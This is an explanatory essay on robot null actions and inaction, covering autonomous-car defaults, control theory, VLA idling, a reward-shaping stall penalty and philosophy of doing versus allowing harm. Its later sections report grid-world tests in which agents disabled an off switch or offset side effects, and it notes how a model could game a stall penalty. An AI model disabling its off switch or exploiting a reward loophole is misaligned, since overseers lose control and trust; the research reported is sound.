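After the Cruise collision, the open question was whether a person was under the car. Moving even a few metres risked killing her, while waiting a minute would have blocked one lane that the rescue was going to close anyway. At a dark traffic light, the uncertainty is usually about whose turn it is. Crossing slowly is about as risky as it is for human drivers at the same junction, and each minute of waiting makes the jam worse. A sensible rule would keep a car still after any contact with a person or an unidentified object, and otherwise have it cross carefully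 or park out of the way.

The software has to identify which situation it is in to respond correctly. Cruise already had different responses for different collisions, and its car carried out the wrong one because it had located the woman incorrectly. If the car treated every collision as the dangerous kind, it would not have to tell them apart, but it would block some lanes after minor scrapes. Koopman considers a brief wait for remote staff acceptable, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. The delay would usually be short if staff connected within five seconds, as they did that night.

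But his remedy depends on the remote staff, who were overwhelmed by the power cut. A car that hit someone during the outage could have had to wait in the same queue as cars that needed help with traffic lights. Waymo's plan to rank problems by urgency could prevent this if collisions come first, but it won't help where the phone network is down. There the car needs its own default, and after a collision the safer one is to stay still and call for help through any channel that works.

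Waymo's other change, having cars ask remote staff less often, shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software. Whether this is safe depends on how often the staff used to correct the cars, which Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include. If the staff nearly always approved what the car proposed, little is lost, but if they regularly stopped cars from pulling out into traffic, the new software has to catch those cases itself.

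A stopped car also needs someone who can move it when the road has to be clear. During the outage, the city's emergency crews did some of this work, removing at least two of the cars. At the hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relies too much on these crews to move its cars.

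## A robot waiting for its neural network's next command

A robot run by a large neural network may have to wait for new commands more than once a second, because the network needs time to compute them. In practice, whatever the robot does in those gaps is its null action. The people who wrote the low-level software chose this behaviour, rather than the network.

### Zero or hold

Control engineers met this problem with controllers that send commands over wireless links. When a message fails to arrive, the actuator can set its input to zero or repeat the last input it received. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two rules on a simple model:

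$$x_{k+1} = A\,x_k + B\,u_k$$

Here $x_k$ is how far the machine is from where it should be at step $k$, and $u_k$ is the input. The controller measures $x_k$ and sends the command $L\,x_k$, where $L$ is a fixed gain. Each command is lost with probability $\nu$, independently of the others. When a command is lost, the zero rule sets $u_k = 0$, which Schenato describes as the actuator doing nothing, and the hold rule sets $u_k = u_{k-1}$. For a single $x$ and $u$, the cost is the expected sum of $W x_k^2 + U u_k^2$ over all steps, so a larger $U$ penalizes strong inputs more. Schenato derived the best gain for each rule, so the choice of gain does not favor either one.

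In his example, $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$, so without control the deviation grows by 20 percent at every step. Neither rule can keep the system stable if the link loses 69.4 percent of commands ($1/1.2^2$) or more. Below that limit both can, at different costs. His equations give these costs for $W = 1$ and a starting deviation of 1:

| Commands lost | Zero, $U=0$ | Hold, $U=0$ | Zero, $U=10$ | Hold, $U=10$ |
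|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86 | 148 |

When large inputs are not penalized, applying zero in place of a missing command always works better than repeating the last input. The best controller then cancels the whole deviation in one step, answering a deviation of 1 with an input of −1.2. If the next command goes missing, repeating −1.2 pushes the machine from 0 to −1.2. When large inputs are heavily penalized, the best inputs are small and change slowly, so the previous one is a good guess at the missing one. Repeating it then works better than applying zero, unless the link loses so many commands that the guess is often several steps old.

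Researchers had often assumed the zero rule, under which an actuator applies zero input when no command arrives. Imer, Yuksel and Basar justified it by noting that zero input uses the least control energy. Schenato thought its main appeal was that it simplified the equations.

The model contains no constant force such as gravity. An engineer applying it to the level link from the earlier sections would define $u$ as the torque added to the 19.6 N m that holds the link up. Under Schenato's zero rule, the actuator would then keep supplying that 19.6 N m. An actuator that cuts the total torque to zero would drop the link, and his comparison doesn't cover that case.

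### What each rule does to an arm

On a real arm, the choice also depends on the command type, because zero means something different for each. The table applies to an arm that compensates for its own weight.

| Command type | Missing command becomes zero | Missing command repeats the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | floats, and keeps drifting if it was moving | keeps accelerating: a leftover 2 N m turns the example link 18 degrees in half a second |
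| Velocity | brakes and stays | keeps moving at the last speed until something stops it |
| Absolute position | travels to the zero pose | finishes the last move and stays |
| Change of position | stays | repeats the last step, so it keeps moving |

When the next command is late, repeating the last one is safe if commands are absolute positions, but dangerous if they are velocities or changes of position. A developer who changes a policy's output from joint positions to joint velocities also has to change how the software handles a missing command, or the arm will keep moving whenever the network is late. With torque commands, neither repeating the last command nor sending zero reliably brings the arm to rest, so the software needs to add damping or switch to position hold.

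### Timeouts

Robot software often combines the rules, using one for a short gap and another for a long one. The Franka arm holds its last input for 20 milliseconds and then stops. The limit is a single missed step on Universal Robots' arms and 200 milliseconds on the Asimov humanoid. This approach fits Schenato's finding that an old input is a reasonable guess only while few commands go missing.

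A large policy is too slow to meet the strictest of these limits. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that its model takes 80 milliseconds to compute its next actions on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, four times as long as the Franka arm waits for a command. Another program therefore has to take the network's output and send the arm a command every millisecond, usually the latest target or a point on the way to it.

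This relay program keeps the arm's control unit supplied with targets, but if the network crashes, the relay can go on repeating the last target and the arm will never register an error. The arm then stays still under power if the targets are positions, but keeps moving if they are velocities. The relay therefore needs its own timeout, longer than the network's slowest normal computation and short enough to limit the damage. If an arm swings at 0.2 rad/s with its hand 0.8 m from the joint, a 200-millisecond timeout lets the hand travel about 3 cm.

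### Chunks of actions

Vision-language-action models usually predict a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they run. Schenato mentions a similar remedy for lossy links, in which the controller sends several future inputs in one message and the actuator takes the next one from its buffer when a message is lost.

In the usual set-up, described in *FASTER* (2026), a server runs the model, the robot sends it observations, and a controller on the robot carries out the actions that come back. In the simplest version, the controller pauses while the model computes and resumes when the new actions arrive. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) calculates how long the robot is paused when it runs $\pi_{0.5}$, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. If one computation takes about 150 milliseconds, a robot that acts 20 times a second stands still for three steps after every eight it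 carries out, or 27 percent of the time.

Delays vary with the model and the hardware. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a typical range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the model ran on a separate server, and communication added 10 to 15 milliseconds.

Many newer systems remove the pause by starting the next computation while the robot is still carrying out the current chunk, which developers call asynchronous execution. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example in which each chunk has 12 actions, the robot uses 8 of them, and the delay is 4 steps. The model takes its observation at step 5 and computes while the robot carries out actions 5 to 8 of the old chunk. The new chunk also starts at step 5, so its first four actions are out of date when it arrives, and the robot uses the other eight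 for steps 9 to 16. By step 16, the robot is acting on an observation 11 steps old, or more than half a second at 20 steps a second.

Under this arrangement, the robot keeps following its earlier plan while it waits. Switching to the new chunk as soon as it arrives can make the arm jerk, because the model planned from a position that the arm has since left. *VLASH* (2025) addresses this by adding the actions already under way to the robot's measured position, so that the model plans from where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. This works for the robot's own body, because the software knows its next moves, but not for a cup that somebody is moving in the meantime.

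Removing the pause also changes how far the robot moves before it can respond to a person. Take the $\pi_{0.5}$ figures and a hand moving at 25 cm/s, and suppose somebody reaches in just after the camera has taken its picture:

- With pauses, the robot finishes computing, carries out eight actions, takes a new picture and computes again. The first action that takes the person into account comes after 0.7 seconds, and the hand has moved for 0.4 of them, or 10 cm.
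- Without pauses, the next picture comes after 0.4 seconds and the new actions 0.15 seconds later. The response is quicker, but the hand has moved the whole time and covered nearly 14 cm.

A separate safety system has to handle a case like this, since both figures are too large to rely on near people.

Action chunks delay the problem of what a robot should do when commands stop, but they don't solve it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* has the old chunk cover the whole expected computation time so that the robot always has an action ready. If the next chunk arrives later than expected, the robot can use up the rest of the old one. With *JEPA-Tuner*'s numbers, that is four more actions, or 0.2 seconds at 20 steps a second. Once the buffer is empty, the robot's low-level software determines whether it stops or keeps moving.

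### Pauses in the training data

A robot may stand still because its network is late with the next command, or because the network is on time but repeatedly commands almost no motion. Developers call the second case freezing or idling, and attribute much of it to how these networks learn.

Most vision-language-action models learn by imitating recordings of people steering a robot by hand. People pause to line up a gripper or to think. Suppose an operator hovers over a cup for ten frames and then lowers the gripper. The recording contains eleven nearly identical images, ten paired with "stay" and one with "go down", and the images don't show why the operator moved on. A policy that always outputs the most likely action will stay, so the next image is the same and it stays again. A policy that chose between the two actions at random, in the recorded proportions, would go down after about eleven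 frames on average.

*OpenVLA* (2024), an influential open model of this kind, had this problem with two datasets. Recordings in BridgeData V2, one of its training sets, began with an action of all zeros, and the trained policy froze, so the developers dropped the first timestep. For LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, they deleted every "no-op", defined as an action with near-zero movement and rotation that doesn't change the state of the gripper. They call this deletion crucial because the policy otherwise learned to imitate the no-ops and froze indefinitely at certain points.

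*VLA-OS* (2025) follows the same procedure for its own LIBERO data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study that adapts OpenVLA to a Universal Robots arm, lists idle steps in the demonstrations among its hypotheses for why the robot freezes.

Physical Intelligence uses a different filter for DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots. In openpi, its published training code, the company attributes DROID's many idle steps partly to the virtual-reality equipment that operators used to steer the arms. The filter skips any moment after which the next chunk of actions would be largely idle. It leaves the recording intact, so a short pause in the middle of a chunk can remain, whereas OpenVLA's method cuts out single frames and joins the frames on either side. Physical Intelligence reports that filtering significantly improved its policies, and it also offers a stricter filter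 that makes them idle less.

The best measurements of the effect come from *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a policy on unfiltered recordings of nine simulated two-armed tasks, and 84.9 percent of its failed attempts contained idling. The actions it sampled in idle states varied only about a sixth as much as elsewhere, so the policy was repeating the same tiny movement rather than wavering between alternatives. The researchers then deleted from the recordings all actions that changed by less than 0.0015 from one step to the next, and had the robot carry out 40 actions from each chunk instead of 20. The share of failures that contained idling fell to 3.5 percent, but even after extensive tuning the filtered policies often succeeded less overall.

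Chen and colleagues suspect that small actions are common where a task needs precision, such as just before a grasp. A threshold on the size of an action cannot distinguish a person who is hesitating from one who is carefully moving a plug by half a millimetre. Filtering the training data also helps only when pauses in that data cause the idling. Their physical robot, a three-fingered hand that inserted a connector into a socket, learned from a simulated expert that never paused, but 90 percent of its failures still involved idling. They attribute this idling to differences between simulation and reality.

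Their own remedy leaves the data unchanged and intervenes when the robot idles. In simulation, when the joints have barely moved for a while, software moves the arms part of the way back towards their starting pose and the policy tries again. On the physical robot, the arm rises 5 cm after two timesteps of almost unchanged commands. Success rose by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on the connector task, where each figure comes from only 20 trials. The method treats stillness as a fault, so it would move the robot even if the robot were waiting on purpose, for example for someone to take their fingers out of the socket.

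### Keeping some of the pauses

*CrafterDojo* (2025) tries to separate useless pauses from useful ones in the survival game Crafter. About half of all actions in its recordings were no-ops, and nearly half of those came while the player's character slept. Its filter deletes the sleeping steps and every run of fewer than 20 no-ops. It treats longer runs as deliberate waiting, such as standing behind a stone while a skeleton shoots arrows, and keeps them. Filtering cut no-ops to about 3 percent of the data, and the trained agent's score rose from 95.5 to 97.7.

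The gain is small and comes from a game, not a real robot arm. For robots, the length of a pause is also a weaker clue to whether it was deliberate. Twenty steps at 20 Hz last one second, and an operator can take longer than that to find the right angle, or to put down the controllers and pick them up again. The rule would keep those pauses but delete a deliberate half-second wait for a cup to stop wobbling.

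### Penalising a model for looking without moving

Inactivity takes another form when a language model controls the robot by calling tools. *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do this in simulation. Some tools move the arm, and others only return information, such as an object's position or whether the task is complete. After the model was trained to imitate a stronger one, it often responded to a check showing that the task was incomplete by calling more information tools until it had used up its allowance of calls.

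Li and colleagues therefore subtract a stall penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning:

$$r = \text{success} - 0.5 \times \frac{\min(e,\,160)}{160}$$

Success is 1 or 0, and $e$ counts the information calls the model makes between a failed check and its next robot action, excluding the first four after each failed check. The penalty for twenty extra calls is about 0.06. The penalty can never exceed half the reward for success, so a slow success still ranks above any failure.

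The penalty's main use is to distinguish between failed attempts. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task. Without the penalty, if all eight fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With it, an attempt that failed while trying things scores higher than one that failed while asking questions. The method ignores groups whose rewards differ by less than 0.05, so the difference must reach 16 calls to affect training.

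Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 31.2 to 44.0 percent on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark and from 57.8 to 73.3 percent on the LIBERO-Pro benchmark. On RoboTwin tasks that the model solved both before and after training, its information calls fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per attempt. These results are for the whole training method, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

The system also has a null action that the model must choose explicitly. The "wait_ticks" tool keeps every command unchanged for up to 20 ticks of 40 milliseconds, for example while a released object settles. Because this counts as a robot action, the penalty, read literally, applies to a model that puts off deciding but not to one that decides to wait, even though the arm is equally still in both cases. A model could exploit this by waiting one tick after each failed check and then making any number of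 queries, although its limit of 80 robot actions per attempt restricts how often it could do so.

This simulator pauses while the model requests information. Around a physical robot, the cup keeps sliding and people keep walking while the model computes, so requesting information has physical consequences. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Few examples of staying still

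Each of these measures pushes a policy towards moving. Filters remove stillness from the examples, nudges interrupt it, and the stall penalty discourages some of it. The measures are useful, since a robot that freezes over a cup can't do its job, but they leave a policy with few examples in which staying still was correct.

Jang and colleagues also tested this tendency to keep moving by giving two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model instructions that no robot could carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese". Neither version stayed still in any run, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 percent of runs. When the researchers named a different feasible task in the same kitchen, both versions carried it out more than 90 percent of the time. The instruction therefore determined which task the arm attempted, but the arm started moving whether or not the instruction made sense.

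Putting examples of stillness back into the training data only partly solved the problem. Jang and colleagues retrained three copies to hold still, but the only training examples of having no task were blanks, vague requests and random letters. When an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, all three copies moved in every run and completed some task in 66 to 70 percent of runs. They had learned to hold still for meaningless instructions, but "pick up" followed by the name of a missing object resembles a normal instruction.

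The alternative is to make the decision outside the policy, as Jang and colleagues' gate does. The gate wrongly held the arm still for at most 5 percent of valid instructions on five of the six models, and for 22 percent on $\pi_{0.5}$. Most of the errors on $\pi_{0.5}$ were in three tasks, including the one that this model tends to carry out unprompted. The gate only checks whether the instruction changes the policy's output, so it can wrongly hold the arm still when the user asks for something the model would have done anyway.

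Deleting the operators' hesitations from the recordings and keeping their deliberate waits would help, but no filter can tell the two apart from the motor commands alone. An operator who hesitates sends zeros, and so does one who is waiting for a colleague to move their hand off the table. Operators would have to mark deliberate waits as they record them, for instance by pressing a button.

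## A person who keeps still

A person who holds one arm straight out to the side is working even though nothing moves. An adult's arm weighs about 3.5 kg and its centre of mass is about 30 cm from the shoulder, so the shoulder muscles have to supply roughly 10 N m continuously, and they tire within minutes. Standing takes less effort, but the body's weight usually acts a few centimetres in front of the ankles, so the calf muscles have to keep pulling to stop it tipping forward. Someone who faints loses this muscle support and falls, and the body reaches a rest state only when it lies limp.

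Philosophers disagree about whether a person who keeps still is doing something. The question matters in ethics because many people think it is worse to do harm than to let it happen. Krakovna and colleagues claimed in a 2020 paper that an agent does not cause the bad outcomes that happen by default, and that claim also depends on a distinction between causing something and letting it happen.

### Counting the ways to move

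The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this distinction by counting alternatives. His 1993 article *Negation and Abstention*, whose argument he took up again in his book *The Act Itself* (1995), starts with two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, a man pushes the parked vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the man could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not.

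Bennett pictures all the ways the man could move at that moment, including staying still, as points in a square. A fact about his conduct is negative if nearly all of these movements would have made it true, and positive if hardly any would. To decide whether the man made something happen or allowed it, Bennett looks for the least informative fact about his conduct that completes the causal explanation. In the first story, that fact is that he pushed the vehicle, which is positive, so he made it fall. In the second, it is that he did not move the rock into place, even if he was also smiling or making a daisy chain. Nearly all of his possible movements would have made that fact true, so he allowed the fall.

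Suppose Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps perfectly still for two minutes, the dust settles and closes a tiny electric circuit, which sets off some notable event. If he moves at all, the circuit stays open. Very few of the things Henry could do count as keeping perfectly still, so by Bennett's test his stillness is positive and he makes the event happen, but most people intuitively think he only lets the dust fall.

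Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* lists Dinello, Locke and Warren Quinn among the philosophers who raised this immobility objection. In the reverse of Quinn's 1989 version, Henry is in a room with a motion detector, and any movement sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill. Nearly everything Henry could do would kill Bill, so by Bennett's test, if Henry waves his arm, he merely allows the death.

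Bennett held to his view. He argued that in most real situations keeping still has the same effect as almost anything else a person might do, so people get used to treating stillness as letting things happen. They then wrongly apply this habit to the rare case where only stillness produces the result. He also changed the story so that Henry finds it almost impossible to keep still and has to strain to do it. Keeping still then feels like making the event happen, and giving up and moving feels like allowing it not to happen.

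The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a stronger example from *The Act Itself*. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he stays where he is and she suffocates. Few people would say that he did nothing to her. A robot arm is in a similar position when its brake keeps it pressed against a person it has trapped. A critic can reply that the man's weight does the harm, and that by staying still he only fails to remove it.

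### The same count on a robot arm

Suppose the level link from the earlier sections has a motor that can apply up to 60 N m in either direction, and that friction in the joint offsets a torque error of up to 0.5 N m. The link then stays level at any torque from 19.1 to 20.1 N m, which is 1 N m out of a range of 120, or 0.8 percent. So by Bennett's test, an arm that holds still is doing something, just as Henry is.

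Suppose the arm takes target angles instead of torques. The joint can turn all the way round, and a stiff controller with gravity compensation moves the link within a second to any angle it receives and holds it there. The table shows what share of the possible commands gives each result. "Stays level" means within 1 degree of horizontal.

| What the command sets | Weight is at rest a second later | Link stays level |
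|---|---|---|
| Torque, up to 60 N m either way | under 1% | under 1% |
| Target angle, anywhere in the circle | 100% | 0.6% |
| Change of target angle, up to 1 degree either way | 100% | 100% |

Keeping the weight at rest is a positive act when commands are measured in torques, but a negative one when they are measured in target angles, because every command would have had that result. Staying level is positive in the first two rows and negative in the third, where the designer has limited each command to a small step.

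Whether the arm drops the load or allows it to sink also depends on the motor's limits and on how the arm's actions are defined. The link sinks at any torque below 19.1 N m, which is 66 percent of the motor's range. For Bennett, the arm allows the load to sink only if nearly the whole range has that result, and he accepts that his question has no answer when neither share of the range is much larger than the other. If the motor could apply at most 20 N m, the share would be 98 percent, and the arm would clearly be allowing the load to sink. If the actions are target angles instead of torques, none of them drops the load. Adding "cut the power" to the list of target angles makes the drop a rare result, and therefore something the arm does.

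Bennett compared movements by how specific their descriptions are. He knew that this measure was the weak point, and wrote that he "could be using the wrong ruler". He also considered measuring movements by how probable or difficult they are, but could not make either work.

Woollard shows that the comparison by specificity can contradict itself. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" seem equally specific, yet a person may have many more ways of lowering his head than of raising it. Her replacement describes a movement by the length of every muscle at every moment. With $f_n(t)$ for the change in length of muscle $n$ in one movement and $g_n(t)$ for the change in another, the distance between the two movements is

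$$d(f,g) = \sqrt{\sum_{n}\int \left(f_n(t)-g_n(t)\right)^2 dt}$$

She then covers each set of movements with balls of equal radius. One set is larger than another if it needs more balls whenever the radius is small enough.

On a robot, joint angles would replace muscle lengths. Paths on which the angles stay constant or nearly constant would fill a small part of the space, so holding still would be positive whether the arm takes torques or target angles, provided it can follow the same paths either way. Forces don't count in this measure, so a person holding a full suitcase makes the same movement as a person holding an empty one in the same pose.

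But the measure is still a choice, and Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, shows how measuring by velocity can go wrong. If a person can move in any direction on the ground at up to some top speed, their possible velocities form a disc, and velocities faster than half the top speed make up three quarters of it. The test then puts moving fast closer to negative than moving slowly, which Pruss calls "quite wrong". The effect grows with the number of joints. On a seven-joint arm that takes velocity commands, 127 out of every 128 commands drive at least one joint at more than half its top speed.

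Limits on movement cause a further problem. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down. Both presses call the nurse, so two of his three options call her, and the test seems to imply that he calls her by omission. An arm that can move only 1 degree per command is in a similar position. Woollard thinks the solution is to be more careful about which movements count as possible, but for a robot that depends on software limits that an engineer can quickly change.

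### Holding a pose on purpose

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt defined an action as a movement that the agent guides, so his account does not depend on counting. He called behaviour purposive when it is "subject to adjustments which compensate for the effects of forces" that would otherwise disturb it (quoted in Carter). The pupil of the eye adjusts in this way when the light fades, but this is not an action because the person does not guide it. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. Frankfurt's example is a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The driver never touches the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to step in.

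If "movement" includes holding a pose, position hold closely fits Frankfurt's description of purposive behaviour, while floating under gravity compensation alone does not. It is less clear whose action position hold is. If the agent is the policy, and it has sent one target angle and nothing since, the fast control loop underneath resembles the pupil reflex. If the policy keeps monitoring the arm and could send a new target at any moment, it resembles the coasting driver. Likewise, when an arm lets go, the fall is a guided movement only if the controller is monitoring it and could still catch the load.

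Frankfurt's account therefore depends heavily on the ability to step in. Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that this conflicts with Frankfurt's 1969 paper on moral responsibility, which holds that a person can be responsible for what he does even if someone standing by would have prevented him from doing anything else. The objection matters for a robot with a safety controller that would block any attempt to catch the load, because the policy could not affect the fall.

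In *Absence of action*, Randolph Clarke (2012) agrees that holding still is often an action. He describes a child crouching still behind a chair during hide and seek. Her brain sends signals to some muscles and suppresses signals to others, and she keeps her balance with fine adjustments. Her not moving is the same event as her holding still, described in negative terms. But Clarke thinks that most omissions are not events. If he forgets to buy milk on the way home, his not buying it is just the absence of an act.

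Michael Smith, another philosopher, would treat every case of intentional refraining like the child's. If a woman decides not to take a chocolate, he argues, she controls her body by making sure that her arm does not move towards the box. Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, answers that her arms may simply be hanging at her sides. Gravity keeps them there, as it keeps the chocolates in the box. She could move either, but she is not doing anything to keep either in place. If she had put her hands in her pockets to resist temptation, that would have been an action.

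A level robot arm under position hold is like the child, and one that hangs straight down with its motors off is like the woman's arm. A policy that leaves the hanging arm alone may be refraining from moving it, but it performs no act of keeping the arm still.

A load that falls because no torque command arrived is harder to classify. Clarke's conditions for an unwitting omission include that the agent ought to have acted, could have acted, and believed it could. A crashed program fails at least the second condition, so by these conditions the missing command is not its omission, though it may be an omission by the people who should have fitted a brake.

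### Letting go

Quinn, who pressed the immobility objection, took the difference between action and inaction as basic. On his account, a person does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, either his own or that of some object, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. Henry therefore allows Bill's death when he sits still while the dust falls, and kills him when he waves at the motion detector. Quinn thought that, because of this difference, Henry may keep still to save five other people even though Bill dies, but may not wave to save them.

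Quinn holds that a person can do harm through an object. In his example, a passenger could stop a train heading for someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says he kills, because the train acts for him by taking him where he wants to go. If he leaves it running for some other reason and would not mind if someone else stopped it, he only allows the death. By this test, a robot arm left pressing on a trapped hand would do harm if the program kept up the pressure in order to finish gluing a part, but would only allow harm if the arm was left there for some unrelated reason, even though the motor torque is the same in both cases.

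Dropping a load on somebody is one of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls safety net cases, in which someone removes a thing that was preventing harm. Quinn and Bennett class all of these as doing harm, while others follow Philippa Foot and class them all as allowing harm. Jeff McMahan divides them, classing the removal as allowing harm if the agent had provided the protection and it either needed more from the agent to continue or had not yet begun to work.

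McMahan's rule separates two robot arms that look identical from outside. One holds up a weight with its motors and has to keep supplying torque, so if it stops, it allows the weight to fall. The other holds the weight with a closed brake, which continues to support it without further effort from the arm, so if the arm opens the brake, it does the harm. Opening the brake is clearly an action on Quinn's account. The motors are harder to classify, because letting torque fall to zero can be either an action or the end of one, and Quinn offers no further analysis to decide which it is.

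Alan Donagan instead asked what would have happened if the agent had not exercised any agency, for instance because he was asleep. On his view, the agent allows a result that would have come about anyway. Henry therefore merely allows the circuit to close if he is relaxed and comfortable, but he makes it close if he sits still despite a terrible itch, because without that effort he would have moved.

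For the level link, Donagan's question becomes what the arm would do if switched off. Without a brake, the load would fall, so holding it is an intervention and letting go only allows the fall. If a brake closes when the power goes, the load would stay up, so dropping it is the intervention. In Bennett's counterexample, Henry's hand would jerk in a spasm and press an alarm button if he let it. By Donagan's account, Henry actively keeps the alarm silent by suppressing the spasm, although most people would say he just refrains from setting it off.

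Bennett concluded that the two accounts "share the truth between them". He suggested that people are confident that someone allowed a result only when both accounts agree, and unsure when they differ. This fits the robot cases fairly well, since the counts and counterfactuals give different answers for an arm without brakes that relaxes and drops its load. In experiments, Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that people's moral opinion of a behaviour affects whether they call it doing or allowing, so intuitions about Henry may already contain the moral judgement they are meant to support.

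The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected to Bennett's test in 2002 with the case of an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire at the same moment. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, so the test implies that he only allowed the death. Woollard answers in a 2015 book that the question should be whether the relevant fact about his behaviour, that he fired, would have been true for most of the ways he could have moved, not whether the victim would have died.

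Frances Kamm argued in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons against doing harm that rest on the victim's status may apply to machines too. Reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view may not apply if the machine has no experiences. Woollard wrote in 2023 that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

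## A robot penalised for side effects measured against inaction

A side-effect penalty compares the world at each time step with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. The penalty therefore depends on what the robot's motors do when the robot does nothing. Philosophers can leave hard cases of doing and allowing undecided, but a programmer must define doing nothing precisely enough to compute the penalty.

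### Reward minus impact

A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings without needing to. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues contrast two cases. An agent in a hurry to cross a room walks into a vase that it could have gone around, and an agent with the task of making an omelette breaks eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

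$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of distance. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, while the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. The designer doesn't have to list everything in the house that the agent should leave alone.

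The penalty's weight is hard to choose. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the usual method of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its job. They warn that lowering it in fixed steps can lead straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

### Which state to compare with

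The simplest baseline is the world's starting state, which can be defined without a null action. But the world also changes without the agent, and the agent is penalised for those changes too. In the sushi restaurant from the 2018 paper, a customer eats the dish when it reaches the end of the conveyor belt. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

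The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is no longer penalised for it. A different problem appears when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an agent that has rescued it is penalised for the difference at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting.

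To remove that incentive, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalised for the rescue only once, when it takes the vase off the belt, because doing nothing after that leaves the vase where it is.

A comparison one step long misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the break is what would have happened anyway. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and compares them. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole rollout, with less weight on later steps:

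$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x(s_k)$$

Here $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states the world passes through if the agent does nothing from $s$ onward, and $V_x$ measures what the agent could still achieve in each of them. The discount $\gamma$ is just below 1.

Krakovna and colleagues assume a null action that has "the same effect as the agent being turned off during the given time ...", and the inaction baseline, the stepwise baseline and the rollouts all rely on it. A robot arm goes limp for that step if "the agent" includes the low-level controller, but it may hold its last target if "the agent" means only the policy.

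### How to measure the distance

The 2018 paper builds on reachability. Write $R(x;y) = 1$ if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ at all, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

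Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

Turner's measure, attainable utility, replaces the states with a set $\mathcal R$ of other goals that the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|$$

$V_r(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued goal $r$. The goals need not be sensible, and Turner drew them at random in the first tests.

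The absolute-value bars in this formula mean that attainable utility counts every change, including an increase in what the agent can achieve, while relative reachability counts only losses. One reason to count increases is a test in which an off switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of both measures that counted only losses, but left it alone under the versions that counted every change. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting every change also penalises the agent more for improving anything.

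### Tests on small boards

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices on grid worlds a few squares across. The agent learned a table of values for every state and action, training for 10,000 episodes in each world. With the starting-state baseline, it took the sushi off the belt under both measures. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the agent put the rescued vase back. With the stepwise baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility avoided both behaviours.

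In these experiments, the agent had two advantages that a physical robot lacks. The researchers gave it a perfect model of what the null action would do in every state. They also chose the weight $\beta$ for each world, from eight values between 0.1 and 300, by scoring the agent against their true preferences, which the agent never saw.

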